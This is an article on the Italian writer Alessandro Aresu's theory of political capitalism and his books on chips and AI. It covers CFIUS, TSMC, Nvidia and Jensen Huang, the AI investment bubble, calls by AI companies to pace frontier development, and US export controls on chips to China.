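# Alessandro Aresu on the geopolitics of AI and the US–China contest over computing power

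## Aresu's career and his idea of political capitalism, 2018–2022

Alessandro Aresu is an Italian policy adviser and writer on the rivalry between the United States and China. He explains that rivalry through national security law and the companies that make computer chips. Those companies matter more each year because artificial intelligence depends on compute, meaning processing power and the chips and data centers that supply it. His main idea is political capitalism, a term he took from the sociologist Max Weber for an economy in which political aims, above all national security, shape companies and markets. He presented the idea in *Le potenze del capitalismo politico* ("The powers of political capitalism") in 2020 and applied it to the chip industry in *Il dominio del XXI secolo* ("The dominion of the 21st century") in 2022. He later published books on AI (2024) and China (2025).

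### Career

Aresu trained in philosophy and law. His teachers included the philosopher Massimo Cacciari, a former mayor of Venice, and the corporate lawyer Guido Rossi, who once headed Italy's stock-market regulator, according to L'Unione Sarda's interview *Alessandro Aresu*, from about the winter of 2022–23. As a student he also met Lucio Caracciolo, editor of the geopolitical review *Limes*, and later became its scientific adviser.

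His government posts are harder to date. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank, published a biography of him while he was still writing the AI book, which came out in 2024. It lists more than ten years of work for the Italian state, including an undated seat on the board of the Italian Space Agency and a period as counselor to Mario Draghi, prime minister from February 2021 to October 2022. Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that he was also working with the government that followed Draghi's, on universities, research and technology. The biography gives his job at that point as chief of policy staff at the Ministry of University and Research.

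It is unclear whether he still has that job in 2026. The ministry's register of outside advisers, Ministero dell'università e della ricerca's *Elenco degli incarichi a tempo determinato conferiti a esperti o consulenti* (2026), dated 15 June, does not include him, but it doesn't cover staff posts, so his absence is weak evidence that he has left. He more likely still holds the Limes role and the scientific directorship of the Scuola di Politiche, a school of public policy in Rome. Both appear on a page from June 2025, newitalianbooks' *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), though its biographical text looks several years older. Aresu has written about the security state while working for a government, and according to the think tank's biography, his opinions are strictly personal.

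### What political capitalism means

In *Economy and Society*, Weber used the term "political capitalism", or "politically oriented capitalism", for ancient systems that bound political power and economic needs tightly together, as *Capitalismes politiques en guerre* (Aresu, de Catheu and Gressani, 2023) explains. The usual examples are tax farming and lending for wars, where profit depends on the ruler rather than on an open market. Weber thought modern capitalism broke with these systems because it rested on a new rationality of its own, but the break was not complete. In *Geopolitica dell'Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), an interview with the researcher Valentina Reda, Aresu points out that Weber, like the economists Werner Sombart and Joseph Schumpeter, saw capitalism as lasting mainly into the nineteenth century. Organization and bureaucracy then changed it so much that all three were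 unsure whether to keep calling it capitalism.

Aresu applies Weber's category of political capitalism, which Weber used for antiquity, to the present. He looks for several signs of it. Governments use trade, finance and technology for political ends. They designate some industries as strategic and some companies as enemies because of where the companies are based or who owns them. They compete inside the bodies that set international technical standards, and their security bureaucracies intrude on economic freedoms. Aresu and colleagues note that these practices have precedents. Britain restricted technology and skilled labor in the nineteenth century, and the Western powers coordinated export controls during the Cold War. From the fall of the Soviet Union to the mid-2010s, Western elites mostly assumed that trade promotes peace and that technology is a public good for the whole world, but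 this belief had changed by the 2020s.

In rough outline, Aresu's argument about national security starts with supply chains. A phone or a car depends on a chain of linked companies, sometimes thousands of them, located in some countries and not in others. Nearly all advanced technology has both civilian and military uses; Aresu likes the film director Hayao Miyazaki's example of the airplane, a beautiful object that can also kill. When two great powers compete, each has reason to worry about the other's hold on any link in the chain, and the number of such links grows as technology spreads through the economy. Security reasoning therefore spreads from weapons to investment, trade, data and research, a process Aresu calls the enlargement of national security. He told Reda that he had expected it to become the distinctive political fact of the age, the one that "devours" politics.

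That last step is a bold one, because security reasoning can spread a long way without taking over everything else. Aresu supports it by citing the course of the rivalry and the views of people such as Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden. Sullivan's views are weak evidence, since security was his job. Aresu has better evidence from Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, whom he quotes in a paper for the Paris think tank, *De-risking and tech supply chains* (2023). She said in April 2023 that Washington would hold to its security concerns "even when they force trade-offs with our economic interests". However, Aresu also notes in the paper that trade between the United States and China reached a record in 2022. The enlargement had changed which goods and companies governments watched, but had much less effect on how much the two countries bought from each other.

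His favorite illustration comes from Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank. In 2007 a Swiss newspaper asked Greenspan whom he favored in the coming presidential election. He replied that global market forces had largely replaced policy decisions in the United States and that, "national security aside", it hardly mattered who won. Historians and sociologists such as Adam Tooze, Quinn Slobodian and Wolfgang Streeck have quoted the remark as a confession that markets had taken over from politics. Aresu thinks they should have stressed the exception for national security instead. In his reading, Greenspan treated security as a dull space full of generals, separate from the economy, and it later grew to cover much of what he had assigned to the market. Export controls, which ban sales of listed goods to certain countries or require a license for them, returned to government decisions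 that had been left to the market. Greenspan's remark was an aside and proves little, but it shows how small the exception looked to an informed person in 2007.

Aresu uses the term "political capitalism" differently from the economist Branko Milanovic, who sees the United States as the model of liberal capitalism and China as that of political capitalism. Aresu's paper describes the United States as a democratic variety of political capitalism. He grants that it has a vibrant private sector, the world's largest financial markets and companies with great influence over politicians. But it also has hundreds of military bases abroad, a defense budget of $886 billion for 2024, and a navy that world trade depends on for security. He describes China as an authoritarian society with a broader concept of national security than the American one, which Xi Jinping has widened further.

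Milanovic and Aresu are partly answering different questions. Milanovic classifies countries by the kind of capitalism they practice, which puts a democracy and a one-party state in separate categories. Aresu asks what governments do with companies once they see another country as a threat, and there the tools do look alike. But his broader use of the term makes it less useful for telling countries apart. Aresu and colleagues also want to study Russia, including its failures, as a case of political capitalism. If the United States, China and Russia all qualify, readers have to rely mostly on the adjectives "democratic" and "authoritarian" to explain how they differ.

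### Investment screening and the 2020 book

Before the book, Aresu worked through an example of political capitalism in *Geopolitica della protezione* ("The geopolitics of protection"), an essay *Limes* published in 2018. The essay takes the word "protection" from the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan and uses it to cover the defense of citizens against technology, the bargaining between states and large technology companies, and the tools with which states control investment. These tools take up much of the essay, and the main example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a committee of several government departments, under the treasury secretary, that reviews foreign investments in American companies.

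President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. It gained force after 1986, when the Japanese company Fujitsu showed interest in buying Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the founding firms of the American chip industry. The commerce and defense departments and the National Security Agency objected. A defense official, Stephen Bryen, warned that the country might lose the technology race by default. Congress then passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which lets the president, after a CFIUS review, suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover that threatens national security. Later laws revised the committee's powers but left "national security" vague. Aresu thinks the vagueness is deliberate because, he writes, national security for an empire is whatever the empire wants it to be.

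The cases he collects from 2016 to 2018 show how broadly the phrase could be applied. President Obama blocked a Chinese fund's purchase of the American business of Aixtron, a German company in the chip industry, and the fund dropped its €670 million bid. President Trump blocked the $1.3 billion sale of Lattice Semiconductor to a fund with Chinese state money behind it. In March 2018 he also stopped Broadcom's $117 billion bid for Qualcomm. This case is the most telling of the three because Broadcom was based in Singapore. The security concern was that the takeover would damage American research and leave Chinese companies to dominate 5G standards.

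ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, fits the thesis less neatly. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea, and barred it from buying American components for seven years. Unable to get chips from Qualcomm and Intel, the company announced in May that it was ceasing operations. Xi Jinping asked Trump to intervene, and in June the United States relaxed the penalty, though it later placed an American monitor inside the company. If national security overrode everything else, ZTE would presumably have gone out of business. Instead, two heads of state settled whether it would survive, which is closer to "political capitalism" than to a strict rule of security.

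Later events supported some of the essay's claims. Aresu noted that China then made only 16% of the chips it used and aimed for 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. He argued that stopping China from reaching those targets was an indirect goal of American security policy. Four years later, Washington imposed sweeping chip restrictions on China. Aresu also wrote that Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, was free to make semiconductors or retire to the beach, but could not act against the Communist Party's aims. In November 2020, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing of Ma's financial company, Ant Group, days after Ma publicly criticized Chinese regulators.

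*Le potenze del capitalismo politico* widens the inquiry from one committee to sanctions, investment screening, export controls and industrial policy. The American legal tools are old. In his 2023 paper, which restates the book's view, Aresu goes back to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and the Defense Production Act of 1950, wartime emergency laws that remain in force. The dollar's global role extends American sanctions far beyond American territory. Investment screening rests on a principle from 1933 that nobody has a "vested right" to trade with the United States. This legal history is probably the strongest part of his case against treating the United States as simply the home of free markets, because the statutes long predate China's rise and anyone can check them.

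China works through the Party more than through case-by-case review. The 2018 essay describes military-civil fusion, the policy of turning commercial advances in fields such as shipping and telecommunications into military ones. It also quotes Xi telling scientists and engineers in 2014 that the country could not remain a technological appendage of others. A 2017 law covers the duties of Chinese citizens and companies toward the intelligence services. Chinese companies have far less room than American ones to lobby and sue, and Aresu does not claim otherwise.

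Aresu gives antitrust a lot of space in a book about national security because it affects who holds power inside the American system, where money strongly influences politics. He takes seriously the work of Lina Khan, the legal scholar whom Biden later made head of the Federal Trade Commission, and of the "neo-Brandeisian" school, named after a Supreme Court justice who distrusted economic concentration. The 2018 essay had already used Amazon, the subject of Khan's best-known work, as a test case. Amazon had supplied the CIA since 2013, was pursuing a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and had raised its lobbying spending by 400% since 2012. It needed permission to expand from a government that needed its servers. A state that depends on its largest technology companies in this way has a security reason not to break them up, regardless of the antitrust case against them.

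### From laws to factories

Laws determine who may forbid a sale, but understanding why the ban would hurt requires knowing who makes what. *Il dominio del XXI secolo* turns to companies, people and factories. Its subtitle includes the phrase "invisible war", and Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that the war is invisible in two senses. The processes at stake, such as etching silicon with plasma, are too small to see, and hardly anyone has heard of the companies and engineers who control them.

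Many companies help make an advanced chip. A company such as Apple, Qualcomm or Nvidia designs it but owns no factory that could make it. The designer sends the plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry builds up the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon, using machines from a few specialist suppliers. The hardest of these machines to replace are the EUV lithography systems from ASML of the Netherlands, which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The German company Zeiss supplies their optics. Another plant, often in Southeast Asia, packages and tests the chip, and workers in China commonly put it into a phone or computer.

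Some of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few companies can perform them that a government can use them to deny others access. ASML builds all the world's EUV machines and two Korean companies make 44% of the world's memory chips, according to Principus, which draws on *Chip War* (2022) by the American historian Chris Miller. The largest foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), made around 85% of the most advanced chips, according to *A new look at the microchip's midlife crisis* in strategy+business. Business Standard's review of Miller's book puts Taiwan's share at 37% of the new computing power the world adds each year, and at 41% of the world's chips, against 15% for China. These figures date from around 2022 and nearly all come from Miller, so they don't independently confirm one another.

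Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, is the central figure of the 2022 book. He was a child in China and Hong Kong during the Second World War, then made his career in the United States at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Taiwan had political reasons to want someone like him, because its economy minister, K. T. Li, had seen that American-owned plants on the island could make an attack from the mainland less likely. Texas Instruments opened the first chip assembly plant there in 1969. Chang's company would design no chips of its own, so designers could hand over their plans without helping a competitor. Chipmaking equipment is so expensive that it is profitable only at huge volumes, so each new customer made TSMC harder to catch. In the 2024 book Aresu calls the company "il miglior fabbro", the better craftsman, a phrase of Dante's that T. S. Eliot used for Ezra Pound. In the passage that Doppiozero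 quotes, TSMC's customers do the inventing and the company reproduces their ideas without error.

Money alone would not be enough to copy this. AmCham Taiwan's *All Eyes on the Global Semiconductor Industry* (2023), which also discusses Miller, adds that it takes dedicated engineers and a network of trust with customers and suppliers, both of which take years to build. Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that Taiwan had become a victim of its own success, since the world cannot depend so heavily on a place whose political status is uncertain.

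American officials had a similar worry by 2021. In his 2023 paper, Aresu singles out a White House review of supply chains from that June, which found that the Defense Department could not ensure access to secure chip supplies. A planned supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory had switched from Intel to TSMC because Intel was running late. Yet defense accounts for less than 1% of the chip market. A government that wants the best chips for its weapons needs factories that depend on sales of chips for phones and data centers, so it has to bargain with companies that have other priorities. The turn to factories improves on the 2020 argument by showing the limits of a security law as well as its reach.

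Aresu also treats oral histories, company histories and news reporting as evidence. He ranks the reporters Cheng Ting-Fang and Lauly Li of *Nikkei Asia* with the best war correspondents. In 2021 they reported that the Chinese memory maker Yangtze Memory had kept hundreds of people working for two years to trace the origin of everything in its plants, down to the screws and bearings. Aresu comments drily that Washington needed no classified information to plan its controls, because it could read the newspaper.

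In a counterpart to Greenspan's remark, Chang said in December 2022 that "globalization is almost dead" and that free trade was too, The Generalist (2022) reported. Aresu counts Chang among those who share his reading. Chang's view is more persuasive than a security official's because he built his company on open trade.

### Reception

Institutions took up the term "political capitalism" from Aresu's 2020 book. Aspen Institute Italia included his October 2020 essay "Capire il capitalismo politico" ("Understanding political capitalism") among the readings for *The future of NATO* (2021), a project on the Atlantic alliance. In January 2023 the French review *Le Grand Continent* launched a weekly series on "political capitalisms at war", with Aresu as co-director, although the book had no French translation yet. Both uses came from people already interested in strategy, and they don't show whether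 the argument survives criticism.

In *Cina-Usa*, the sociologist Paolo Perulli (2023) called the 2022 book the best study of geopolitics then available in Italy and said that it reads like a novel. He accepted its main claim, that China and the United States are both political capitalisms, the first led by the Communist Party and the second by the military-industrial apparatus. He was less sure that American pressure would work. China was on course to award 77,000 doctorates a year in science and technology by 2025, against 40,000 in the United States, and he judged that China had already overtaken it. He also thought that every recent attempt to bring production back to America had failed. That judgment was premature, because by September 2023 AmCham Taiwan was reporting that TSMC had expanded its plans in Arizona.

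Perulli is more deeply worried about democracy. He finds in the book the political realism of Thomas Hobbes and of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined sovereignty as the power to decide on the exception. Perulli observes that in Aresu's world the exception has become normal, and he asks what then remains of democratic politics, or of the values that the West says it is defending against China. He takes the book's answer to be that national security is what really drives world politics and that every large democracy will use it more. That forecast may well be right, but it doesn't answer Perulli's question about what ought to limit such power. He returned to the problem from the Chinese side in his Doppiozero review of the 2025 book, where he asked for a more critical analysis of the Chinese model and suggested starting with Aresu's own classics, Weber and Schmitt.

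## The 2024 book on AI: computing power, Nvidia and the people behind it

*Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The geopolitics of artificial intelligence") runs to nearly 600 pages. Aresu applies the method of his chip book to AI, asking which companies make the machines that AI runs on, who founded them and who paid. Nvidia, the American designer of GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, replaces TSMC as the central company. When Reda interviewed him in late 2024, Aresu said that AI consists of algorithms, data, researchers, capital, compute and data centers. He thinks the public pictures small groups of people working magic in San Francisco offices and forgets the factories, water, copper and steel.

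### The compute thesis

Aresu had used a shorter list earlier that year in *Gli Stati Uniti e la geopolitica nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), his preface to the Italian edition of *The New Fire* by Georgetown University scholars Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie. Buchanan and Imbrie reduce AI to data, algorithms and compute. Developers use compute to run algorithms that learn from data. Buchanan later became President Biden's special adviser on AI, so Aresu recommends the book to Italians partly as a guide to how Washington thinks.

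Aresu told Reda that the recent acceleration in AI came partly from data but largely from compute. The basic algorithms are old. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on neural networks that dates back some forty years. Newer designs followed, most importantly the Transformer of 2017, which handles all the words of a sentence at once. Aresu admits that his view is Nvidia's own thesis and suits its interests, but he says that "for now, Nvidia is right."

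AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, supports Aresu's argument. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Similar networks had existed for decades, but by 2012 researchers also had a huge archive of labeled pictures and chips fast enough to train a network on it.

Evidence on more recent progress gives the thesis less support. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Kaplan says that public estimates have typically been too high. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho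 and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match last year's result with roughly a sixth of the compute.

Anthropic knows its own training runs, so Kaplan's account is good evidence about Claude but weaker evidence about other developers. It suggests that compute was not the main source of gains in the last few years. It is weaker evidence against Aresu's longer history, which covers the period when developers went from two gaming cards to whole data centers. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage of compute can slow algorithmic progress too.

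Aresu points to Nvidia's sales as evidence, but sales measure how much compute AI companies thought they needed, not how much it improved their models. Compute could still deserve most of the attention in a book on geopolitics, even if it accounts for the smaller part of recent progress. A government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can keep a good algorithm from leaving the country in a published paper or with a researcher who moves abroad.

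The preface also notes that readers of *The New Fire*, which came out in English in 2022, could have wrongly concluded that Google, with its enormous budget and its own AI chips, would take the lead in hardware from Nvidia. Google bought fewer Nvidia products than it otherwise would have, but it kept buying them, and Nvidia's lead grew. Google has since launched new processors for both training and running models, according to Startmag, an Italian business site that republishes Aresu's newsletter.

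### Huang, Li and Hassabis

Aresu tells this history through scientists and founders because he thinks their judgment decided which companies were ready when demand came. His main example is Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and ran it until November 2026. Aresu says the data-center business that made Nvidia rich did not exist fifteen years before the interview with Reda, but the company was already investing in it. By 2014 Nvidia was reporting higher revenue from supercomputers and data centers. In 2017, at TSMC's thirtieth anniversary, Huang told an audience of chip executives how fast the market for deep learning, the technique behind AlexNet, would grow. Nvidia has also moved from selling only chips to selling whole systems, including equipment that links thousands of processors, and Aresu describes it as a kind of head of the supply chain.

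Aresu watched that 2017 event on video while writing about TSMC, and noticed that every executive wore a suit except Huang, who wore a black leather biker jacket. In *Jensenmania* (2024), an essay on the cult of Huang, Aresu says he decided on 6 December 2022, during the ceremony for TSMC's factory in Arizona, to write a book about him. President Biden was to speak, but Aresu mainly wanted to know whether Huang would put on a tie, and Huang wore the jacket again.

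In his humorous essay, Aresu compares Huang's jacket to Steve Jobs's dark turtleneck, since both men believed they had a product that would define an era. But Huang's following is largely Asian and Asian American. Students from Singapore to Hanoi see a technology leader who looks like them, and Aresu thinks Europeans miss how much this matters. An undated Italianto summary of an interview with Aresu describes an eight-year-old outside a Taipei restaurant with a sign saying he wants to work for Nvidia in ten years.

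Huang also differs from the brilliant dropout of Silicon Valley legend. He earned an engineering degree in Oregon, then a master's at Stanford while he worked and raised children. Aresu calls this a Confucian model grafted onto American opportunity, in which students get the best marks, finish their degrees and bring their parents to the graduation ceremony.

By July 2024 Aresu had listened to several hundred hours of Huang's speeches. This research is unusually deep, but it is also risky because so much of the story comes from the man who was selling the product. Aresu notices the problem when he cannot tell who bought the first jacket, because Huang sometimes says his wife did and sometimes says he bought it himself.

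Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave no reason and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Press accounts, including Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026), linked his departure to a two-week scandal involving alleged espionage and his private life, but they do not establish the allegations or the link.

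In *Jensenmania*, Aresu had described how Apple coped with such a loss. After Jobs died, the supply chain run by managers such as Tim Cook and Jeff Williams became even more efficient, without a famous face. Nvidia may manage the same, since its engineers and suppliers are still there. But Huang personally handled close relations with customers, suppliers and politicians, including President Trump, as Il Post notes in *Un problema per Nvidia è un problema per l'AI* (2026). If Aresu is right about political capitalism, those relations were a large part of the job, and a successor can't simply inherit them.

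Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, represents data in Aresu's account. She started ImageNet, the image archive on which AlexNet won its contest. In *Fei-Fei Li. IA* (2024), an essay on her autobiography, Aresu writes mostly about Robert Sabella, who taught her mathematics at a high school in New Jersey after her family emigrated from China. Sabella encouraged her to apply to Princeton and lent her family money to open a small laundry. He died in 2011, the year before AlexNet. Aresu read every issue of a science-fiction fanzine that Sabella wrote for a few readers, and found a column in which Sabella sarcastically argued for closing the borders, asking who needs people who enrich our society and our economy.

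Demis Hassabis's career shows how much a company can do with talent, but also that it needs capital. He founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg, a New Zealander, had worked at an AI institute in Lugano that an Italian entrepreneur founded with money from an artichoke liqueur. Aresu admires DeepMind's bet on European talent and thinks it is still right, even though Google bought the company. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In the preface, Aresu illustrates the hype around AI with an electric toothbrush sold with "A.I." on its packaging, then quotes Hassabis's complaint that the noise obscures the science.

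In Aresu's view, American strength rests on attracting people from elsewhere, especially Asia. Huang and Lisa Su, who heads Nvidia's rival AMD, are relatives, and both come from Taiwan. The heads of Microsoft and of Google's parent company come from India. China trains more scientists and engineers than any other country, and many of its researchers have moved to the United States. Aresu asks whether American technology will suffer if tension with Beijing and resistance to immigration reduce that flow.

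Biographies can't settle that question, since nobody writes them about engineers who stayed in Chengdu. Some figures from the 2025 AI Index Report fit his picture. According to Making Pharma Industry's *Geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 interview with Aresu, China produced over 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and the United States 9.2%. In 2024, American organizations released 40 notable models and Chinese ones 15. Publication counts are a poor measure of quality, and the number of models also reflects funding.

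### Concentrated capital and the bubble question

Aresu argues that AI development favors companies that already have a lot of capital. Developers and their investors expect larger systems with more compute to perform better (the scaling law), and more powerful infrastructure costs more. The wealthiest companies can then use their advantage to fund the next, more expensive round, while venture capital, the traditional source of money for Silicon Valley start-ups, often can't keep up. Aresu told Reda that the result is an oligopoly of competing American companies and a separate, smaller Chinese one. Both depend on the same wider industry of chips and data centers, and on the hundreds of thousands or even millions of people who assemble electronics at Foxconn and similar companies. He therefore considers the relation between capital and labor one of the two real political questions about AI,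 along with American antitrust.

According to the AI Index, AI investment in 2024 was more than $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The amount needed to compete has kept rising since. But Aresu's view of who invests in AI was too narrow. He described Microsoft as effectively the owner of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and said OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, some of it from individual investors, according to Startmag. It also joined the Japanese group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment fund MGX in Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers.

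Nvidia also became a financier. In August 2026 it formed partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to mobilize another $500 billion, as Aliperto (2026) reported in *AI factory, Nvidia si allea coi fondi per mobilitare 500 miliardi*. Nvidia has also put an estimated $99 billion into AI companies, many of which buy its chips. Il Post gives the example of CoreWeave, which fills data centers with Nvidia GPUs and rents out the computing power. Nvidia owns about 12% of CoreWeave, so it helps fund the growth of its own customer. Critics call this circular financing. It strengthens Aresu's point about concentration but makes Nvidia's sales a less reliable sign of independent demand.

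When Reda asked about public misunderstandings of AI, Aresu said Nvidia would take in about $100 billion from data centers that year, which could not be dismissed as a bubble. The actual figure was higher, at $115.2 billion, up from $47.5 billion the year before, according to Opportimes (2026). The following year, Nvidia's total revenue reached $215.9 billion and its net profit $120.1 billion, more than its data-center revenue a year earlier. Fortune reported that Nvidia also became the first company to reach a valuation of $5 trillion.

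The PHLX index of chip stocks then lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), listed investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centers. Huang's exit added to the uncertainty, although Tremolada (2026), in *La love-spy-story di Nvidia non farà scoppiare la bolla dell'Ai*, argued that it would not burst the AI bubble, at least for now.

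Neither the index's fall by a quarter nor record profits can show whether there was a bubble, because Nvidia's customers so far spend far more on AI than they earn from it. Aresu said in the 2025 interview that data centers could not keep growing at the same rate and that companies would turn to robotics and biotechnology. He had also told Reda that the dot-com crash of 2000 did no lasting damage to American power. That argument is about states, which can keep their engineers, companies and infrastructure even when investors lose a fortune.

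### Apocalyptic talk and AI risk

Aresu is suspicious of companies that warn about the end of the world. He told Reda that they use apocalyptic thinking to distract from every other problem. In his account, a company names one gigantic danger, claims that it alone understands the danger, and concludes that everyone should let it do as it likes. In the preface he complains that such scenarios crowd out discussion of talent. By 2025 he was blunter, and told Making Pharma Industry that Silicon Valley would keep announcing "decisive dates" such as 2027 "with the sole aim of making money".

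Aresu sees some truth in the imagery. He says a data center looks a little like science fiction because people bring electricity and water to rows of machines in a building where almost nobody works. Most of the jobs end with construction. He grants that stories such as a film about machines that feed on energy can draw attention to real questions about electricity and labor, but he doesn't discuss with Reda whether advanced AI could escape human control.

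The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Aresu's account of the companies' motives. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

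People who want the government to leave them alone don't usually ask it for the power to stop their work. The employees' letter is especially awkward for Aresu because many signers presumably own shares in companies that a slowdown would hurt.

But a weaker version of his suspicion remains plausible. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Large companies can afford tests and lawyers that a newcomer can't, and a company that helps to write the standards can fit them to its own practices. Whether the charge is right depends on details that the proposal leaves open, such as who appoints the evaluators and whether the rules spare smaller developers. The proposed duties would fall on frontier laboratories, so they would at first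 bind the companies that asked for them.

Commercial interest can also lead companies to play down AI's risks. Huang, whose company earned more the faster everyone built, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). If a laboratory's warnings deserve suspicion because of what it sells, so do a chipmaker's reassurances, though a motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true.

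The preface offers a better starting point for policy than the remarks about motives. Aresu compares AI with nuclear weapons and notes that the United States and China have no stable principle comparable to mutually assured destruction on which to build agreements. Private companies also have a larger role, and the line between civilian and military uses keeps moving. He says this complexity does not excuse governments from deciding what public policy should do. He adds that talk of rules is effective only when it comes from those with their own companies, money, military strength and technology. The United States has all of these, so by his standard, rules of the kind Amodei wants could be effective if Washington adopted them.

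### Reviews of the book

Reviewers liked the biographies and the attention to hardware. Falasca (2024), in *Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the use of life stories was one of the book's most original features and praised its treatment of the Gulf monarchies, which are trying to turn oil money into computing power. Laura Testoni, reviewing it in 2024 for an Italian library journal, recommended it to librarians who teach the public about AI. She thought they should explain the companies and interests behind ChatGPT as well as how to write a good prompt. However, she disagreed with Aresu about European regulation.

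Perulli (2024), in *Aresu*, was more critical than he had been of the 2022 book. He enjoyed the portraits but noticed that Aresu presents Chang and Huang as heroes of work and capitalism who want dedication and no unions. He thought the book lacked the evidence, raised by Daron Acemoglu and other scholars, that generative AI may increase inequality and spread disinformation, as well as the research on AI's consumption of natural resources. He blamed these gaps on a sophisticated technological "realism" that neglects the critical side of Weber and of Karl Polanyi, the historian of market society, both of whom Aresu knows well.

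The complaint is partly fair. Aresu accuses companies of using talk of the apocalypse to hide other problems, so readers can reasonably expect him to examine those problems himself. He raised water, energy and factory labor with Reda, but said he had no particular expertise on employment and had stayed cautious about it in the book.

Perulli was most disappointed by the pages on Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. Aresu credits Musk with a cultural and political force that none of his critics can match, and notes that American engineering students most want to work for his companies. Perulli wanted more about what such men do with their power. Testoni liked the book better but had a similar reaction to its portraits of Thiel, the investor Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, who helped invent the modern virtual-reality headset. She saw in them a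 libertarian right with ties to Trump, which Aresu only implies, and thought it needed further study. This is a significant omission in a theory about how political power and business combine, because Aresu explains in detail how Washington uses technology companies but says much less about what their owners want from Washington.

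## US export controls and China's advance, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington had previously punished individual Chinese companies such as ZTE, but these rules applied to a whole country and a whole class of technology. They directly aimed to hold back Chinese chipmaking, which Aresu had seen as an indirect goal of American policy in 2018. The many later changes to the rules show how the other aims of companies, allies and presidents limited the influence of security concerns.

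### The rules at each step of the supply chain

The easiest way for a Chinese company to get a chip like Nvidia's H200, a GPU for training and running large AI models, is to buy one. The 2022 rules blocked Nvidia's best chips at the time, the A100 and H100, by limiting both how fast a chip computes and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then released Chinese versions that computed about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap by judging chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less computing power.

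The Trump administration changed course several times. It required a license for the H20 in April 2025, promised in July to grant the licenses, and in August agreed with Nvidia to take 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. Security alone can't explain that decision, since paying the US government doesn't make a chip less dangerous in Chinese hands. As with ZTE, the episode fits Aresu's idea of political capitalism better than his bolder claim that national security devours politics.

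A year later, few H200s are going to China under license. Drawing on Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington still allows the sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

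A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip needs design software, most of which comes from American suppliers. In August 2022 Washington restricted the software for designing chips with the newest type of transistor. The company also needs a foundry to make the chip. TSMC has the best factories, but it cannot run them without American equipment, and the US "foreign direct product rule" covers some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC therefore needs Washington's permission to make an advanced AI chip in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai. In December 2024 the United States also restricted the fast memory used beside AI processors. The same package targeted 140 companies, including top Chinese chip firms, according to Fortune's *Dutch chip giant ASML forecasts Trump tariffs won't have a 'material impact'* (2024).

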